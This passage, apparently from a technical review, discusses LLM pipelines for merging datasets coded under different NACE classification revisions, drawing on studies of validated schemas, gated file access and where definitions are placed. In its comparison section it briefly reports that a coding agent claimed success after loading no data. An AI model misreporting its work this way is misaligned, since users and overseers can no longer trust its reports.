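Rankothge and colleagues ran the pipeline five times on each of five public biomedical datasets. The program checked each proposal before creating any tables, and ten of the 25 first proposals failed at least one check. The automatic steps repaired nine, and a reviewer fixed the tenth with a one-line comment. These figures count only faults the checks can detect. The checks don't test where descriptive columns belong, for example, and the placement of these columns varied from run to run on one dataset.

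One of the ten failures involved a homonym. A dataset contained seven clinical files, one per group of volunteers, and several files used the same subject numbers. In one run, the model proposed identifying people by subject number alone. The program rejected this because identifiers had to be unique and these numbers weren't. A uniqueness test wouldn't catch a misreading of industry code 38.21, because many records are supposed to share an industry code.

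Rankothge and colleagues also made nine copies of the data, each with one planted error, such as a duplicated row or a word in a column of numbers. The pipeline set aside the affected data in five copies, marked values as missing in one and logged the errors in the other three. But none of the planted errors was a valid code with the wrong meaning.

The check closest to that problem is that the program accepts a model's proposed recoding of a column only if it covers every value in the column. This is essentially Huang's coverage condition, and a concordance table for the wrong revision of the classification can still meet it.

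A general-purpose coding agent based on the same Gemini Pro model received the same folders for comparison. It preserved the values in every run that loaded data, and whenever it declared a unique identifier, it chose a correct one. However, its database enforced all the required identifiers and links in only 17 of 25 runs. In one run, the agent reported success after loading no data. When one sample had two conflicting labels, all three of the agent's attempts produced a table that accepted both as valid, whereas the pipeline kept the first label and set the second aside with a reason.

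The coding agent often understood the data well, so the pipeline's main advantage is that it enforces its rules and records its decisions. A rule about classification schemes could work the same way. If each column of codes were labelled with its revision, a program could block a join between a Rev. 2 column and a Rev. 2.1 column, just as it now rejects a join between text and numbers.

### Making the agent consult a description first

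A description of the data helps only if the agent uses it. In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to enforce this in large collections of files that have no common design. Before any questions arrive, one model proposes what each field means and which fields in different files share a meaning, and a second model tests the proposals against the files. An agent that later answers a question has to open the descriptions relevant to a file before it can add that file to its list of sources. A program blocks any attempt to read a file that isn't on the list.

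The main test was KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 questions about roughly 1,700 real files. The table shows average answer scores out of 100:

| Model | Best of five other agents | OGDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.7 | 53.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58.1 | 68.5 |

Zhang and colleagues then gave an ordinary agent the same ontology but let it read any file without consulting the descriptions. With DeepSeek, this agent scored 60.9, compared with 73.0 for the full system and 56.4 for the ordinary agent without an ontology. Most of the gain therefore came from the system that controlled access to the files. The full system and the ordinary agent also differed in other ways, so blocking files until the agent consulted the descriptions may not account for all of the difference. The full system's score fell to 66.6 when it accepted every proposed description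 without testing it.

The testing caught an error in the description of one spreadsheet of climate measurements. Four of its columns had the same heading, "Age_ky". The first model read the file with software that silently renames repeated headings, and proposed a description with only one such column. The second model read the original headings and rejected the proposal, and the system stored a warning about the repeated name. When the agent later answered a question about the file, it still mistook one of the age columns for a climate index at first, but then noticed the mistake and gave the right answer. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the warning caused the correction, because the agent had also printed the headings.

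Checking a description against the data is less useful when the data fit two meanings. For fields that identify records, the system measures how far the values in two fields, A and B, overlap:

overlap = (number of values in both A and B) ÷ (number of values in the smaller of the two)

Suppose A holds the codes from groups 38.2 and 38.3 of NACE Rev. 2, and B holds those from Rev. 2.1. All four older codes (38.21, 38.22, 38.31 and 38.32) also exist in the newer revision, so the overlap is 1, the highest possible value. The system also considers documentation, which might reveal the difference. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an entry in the ontology can match the observed values without matching their intended meaning.

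They also classified the answers that lost marks. On KramaBench, 68% of these were wrong in substance. The most common error, at 32%, was misinterpreting the task, for example by using the wrong population, period or definition. The other substantive errors were faulty analysis, wrong files or columns, badly cleaned data and failed runs. On a second benchmark, DiscoveryBench, 40% of the lost marks came from faults in the scoring or the reference answers, and 29% from the form or scope of the answer. An agent that counts property developers as builders would be using the wrong definition, but the published categories don't separate such cases from other misinterpretations.

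### Having the model write the conversion

A model can convert each record itself, or it can write a program that does the conversion. Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, compared the two with 222 descriptions of farm fields, which the models had to change from one company's format to a common format for maps. They tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best was Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion, and the table gives its average success rate over three runs:

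| Task | Direct conversion | Generated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field boundaries only | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| Boundaries and identifier | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Boundaries, identifier and area in hectares | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Boundaries, identifier and area converted to acres | 0 | 0.75 |

Direct conversion worked better until the unit changed, after which it failed every time with every model that used it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected file, including the many decimal places of the area, so some of these failures may have been wrong only in the last digits. Direct conversion might have done much better for someone who needs a field's area only to the nearest acre.

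A person can also read generated code, test it on known cases and reuse it. A concordance table suits this approach because the code only has to look up each source category and apply the weights. But code that reads the wrong table will make the same mistake on every record. When Falcão and colleagues tested a pipeline without a human reviewer, the best model failed on a quarter of the files that needed a unit conversion. Generated code therefore needs checks such as those of Rankothge and colleagues.

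### Where to put the definitions

Pipelines usually require a model to answer in a fixed form, such as a list of named fields, that the next program can read. The template for this form, called an output schema, can describe each field, so a developer can put the category definitions in the model's instructions, the schema or both.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether the location matters. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, for example whether the conclusion came before or after the reason. The four categories had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models couldn't rely on a familiar meaning. In one condition, the instructions contained the correct definitions while the template assigned them to the wrong names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the models' extra reasoning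 mode off:

| Model | Definitions in the instructions | Definitions in the template | Correct in the instructions, wrong in the template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

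GPT-5.5 made no mistakes when the definitions appeared in only one of the two locations, but it got about a quarter of the messages wrong when the definitions in the two locations conflicted. A test with consistent definitions would therefore have missed the problem. Turning on reasoning mode raised the score under conflict only to 75.8%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 used definitions in the template less well, but wrong definitions there hardly affected them.

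Such a conflict could easily arise when a scheme changes. A developer might update the instructions to NACE Rev. 2.1 but forget to replace the Rev. 2 definitions in the template. Lin recommends keeping one master copy of the definitions and generating every other copy from it. That copy should also supply the labels on any coded examples, since Mishra and colleagues found that relabelling examples greatly improved agreement with a new scheme.

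Adding a template field where the model must explain its reasoning before giving a label also raised accuracy, by 15 to 24 percentage points in the five set-ups where Lin reports the comparison. All five gave definitions only in the template. Lin didn't test whether the field also helps when two sets of definitions conflict.

The results come from a single small task. The wrong definitions were completely rearranged, whereas an outdated definition usually differs in one or two details. Lin also didn't test agents that call tools or work through several steps. The test includes more capable models than most research on semantic override does, although newer ones have since appeared.

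### The waste treatment record in a repaired pipeline

The labour inspectorate from the earlier example needs the accident rate for waste treatment. Its accident file uses NACE Rev. 2, and its worker file uses Rev. 2.1. The original agent joined the two files on code 38.21, found 15 accidents per 1,000 workers instead of 30, and left the industry off its list. Nobody has tested the following repair as a whole, but each step uses a method described above.

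When the files arrive, the pipeline labels every column of codes with its classification scheme. It uses the publisher's notes or the European timetable to label the accident column "NACE Rev. 2" and the workers column "NACE Rev. 2.1". A program then blocks the join because the two labels differ. If a file doesn't declare its scheme and has no reliable date, the agent asks the publisher.

The pipeline also tests the declarations. The code 38.21 is valid in both revisions, so it can't show which one a file uses, but other codes in the same files can. Property developers have the code 41.10 in Rev. 2 and 68.12 in Rev. 2.1, and neither code exists in the other revision. A workers file that contains 41.10 throughout and never 68.12 almost certainly uses Rev. 2, whatever its heading. An accident file gives weaker evidence, because it may contain few or no accidents at property developers.

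Next, the pipeline needs links between the revisions. It can't link 38.21 in the older revision to 38.21 in the newer one, because their definitions conflict. The older definition, in Statistics Finland's *Standard Industrial Classification TOL 2008* (2008), excludes facilities that sort mixed paper, plastics, cans and metals. The newer definition, in the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *382100 Materials recovery*, explicitly includes sorting those materials.

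Plants in the old class 38.21 move to several new classes: incinerators that recover energy go to 38.22, those that don't go to 38.31, and landfills go to 38.32. The new classes also receive plants from other old classes. Statistics Sweden's *Class 38.32* divides landfilling into non-hazardous waste (38.321) and hazardous waste (38.322), and only non-hazardous waste belonged in the old 38.21. The old 38.21 and the new 38.32 therefore overlap, while the Swedish subclass 38.321 is narrower than the old class. A pipeline with access to five-digit codes could link 38.21 to 38.321, which is more exact.

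To calculate the rate, a program converts the workers back to Rev. 2. The figures below are invented, and they leave out composting and other treatments for simplicity:

| Class in Rev. 2.1 | Workers | Share from the old 38.21 | Workers in the old 38.21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy recovery (38.22) | 10,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Incineration without energy recovery (38.31) | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
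| Landfilling (38.32) | 10,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | | 20,000 |

The file has 600 accidents, so the rate is 30 per 1,000 workers. If each share could be 0.1 too high or too low, the number of workers lies between 17,600 and 22,400, and the rate between 26.8 and 34.1. The whole range is above the inspectorate's threshold of 25, so the agent can put waste treatment on its list. It passes on the range with the rate, so that a later step with a threshold of 28 can treat the answer as uncertain.

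The shares have to refer to workers, because the rate does. Statistics Norway's *Water supply, sewerage, waste management and remediation activities, structural business statistics* shows how the choice of unit can change the shares. When Norway last changed its scheme, it split an old waste class among four new ones and published the numbers of firms and employees in each. Non-hazardous waste treatment received 56 firms with 723 employees, and non-hazardous waste collection 252 firms with 4,402 employees. Treatment therefore has 18% of the firms in these two classes but 14% of the employees.

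The agent now has to record its finding in a register that uses Rev. 2.1. Writing "above threshold" beside 38.21 would send inspectors to materials recovery plants. It can instead write "NACE Rev. 2, class 38.21" if the register has a field for the scheme. It can't mark all three new classes, because the calculation doesn't show whether the accidents happen at incinerators or landfills. If the inspectorate's list of plants still has the old codes, the agent can select the plants without translating anything.

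A single plant is different. Suppose the agent has to update the entry of a plant that has only the old code 38.21. The weights describe thousands of workers and can't show whether this plant is an incinerator or a landfill, so the agent stops and sends the plant's description to a person. The general rule is as follows:

| Link from source to target | Action based on a total | Action on one record |
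| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one, with matching definitions | Translate | Translate |
| Many-to-one | Add up | Translate |
| One-to-many or many-to-many | Apply weights and report the range | Stop, unless other information settles the code |
| Unknown scheme or no link | Stop | Stop |

The program has to apply this rule before any code picks a match. The pipeline for studying side effects of medicines in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) shows why. It uses a medical dictionary in which one term can belong to several branches, with one branch marked as primary. The pipeline keeps only one link per term, so each new link overwrites the last. The dictionary lists the primary branch first, so the surviving link is usually to a secondary one. An agent that later looks up the term finds a single link and has no reason to stop.

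### Costs and the case against

The model fees for these safeguards were low in the published tests. Each run of the pipeline by Rankothge and colleagues cost between 18 and 54 US cents, about the same as the coding agent. With DeepSeek, OGDA cost 2.5 cents per question, compared with 1.5 cents for the ordinary agent without an ontology. With MiMo, it cost about two and a half times as much as the ordinary agent, but with GPT-6-Luna it cost less than half as much. These figures spread the cost of building the ontologies over 343 questions, so someone with only a few questions would pay much more for each.

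People's time probably costs more. In *Schemas That Hold*, reviewers approved two stages of every run and changed the design in six of the 25 runs. Neither study measured how long a pipeline waits for these decisions. A labour inspectorate can wait a day to classify a plant, but a hospital deciding on a patient's treatment may not be able to. Software checks can also add delay, and a reasoner took more than seven minutes on one of Rovai's merged ontologies.

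Tables also go out of date or arrive late. The UN Statistics Division and its partners prepared the table from ISIC Rev. 4 to Rev. 5 between March and October 2024, after the Statistical Commission had endorsed the new scheme's explanatory notes. A pipeline that needed the official links sooner would have had to use its own. Masson explains in *De nouvelles nomenclatures d’activités* that each French firm's main activity code will follow a new scheme from January 2027, and that these codes have many uses outside statistics. An agent with a saved copy of a firm's old code could therefore misread it where no statistician would see the result. Storing the scheme and date with each code would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to maintain them.

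A more basic objection is that stronger models will make most of this structure unnecessary. Falcão and colleagues cite a similar criticism of the Semantic Web, a decades-old effort to attach formal meanings to online data. Some results support this view. GPT-5.5 applied invented categories perfectly wherever Lin put the definitions, as long as the definitions agreed, and Claude Opus 4.8 was right at least 96% of the time. The coding agent also avoided some of the design errors that the checked pipeline made at first. Steps that compensate for weak reasoning, such as a compulsory explanation before each answer, may well lose their value.

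Better reasoning can't recover information that the input doesn't contain, such as which revision a bare code 38.21 comes from. Declared schemes, published definitions and records with both codes should therefore remain useful to any model.

But a stronger agent could collect much of this information itself. It could download both lists of codes, notice that a file contains 41.10, look up the European timetable and ask the statistical office about anything still unclear. People would have to build fewer of these steps by hand. The agent would still need to store the revision with the data, or the next agent would have to work it out again.
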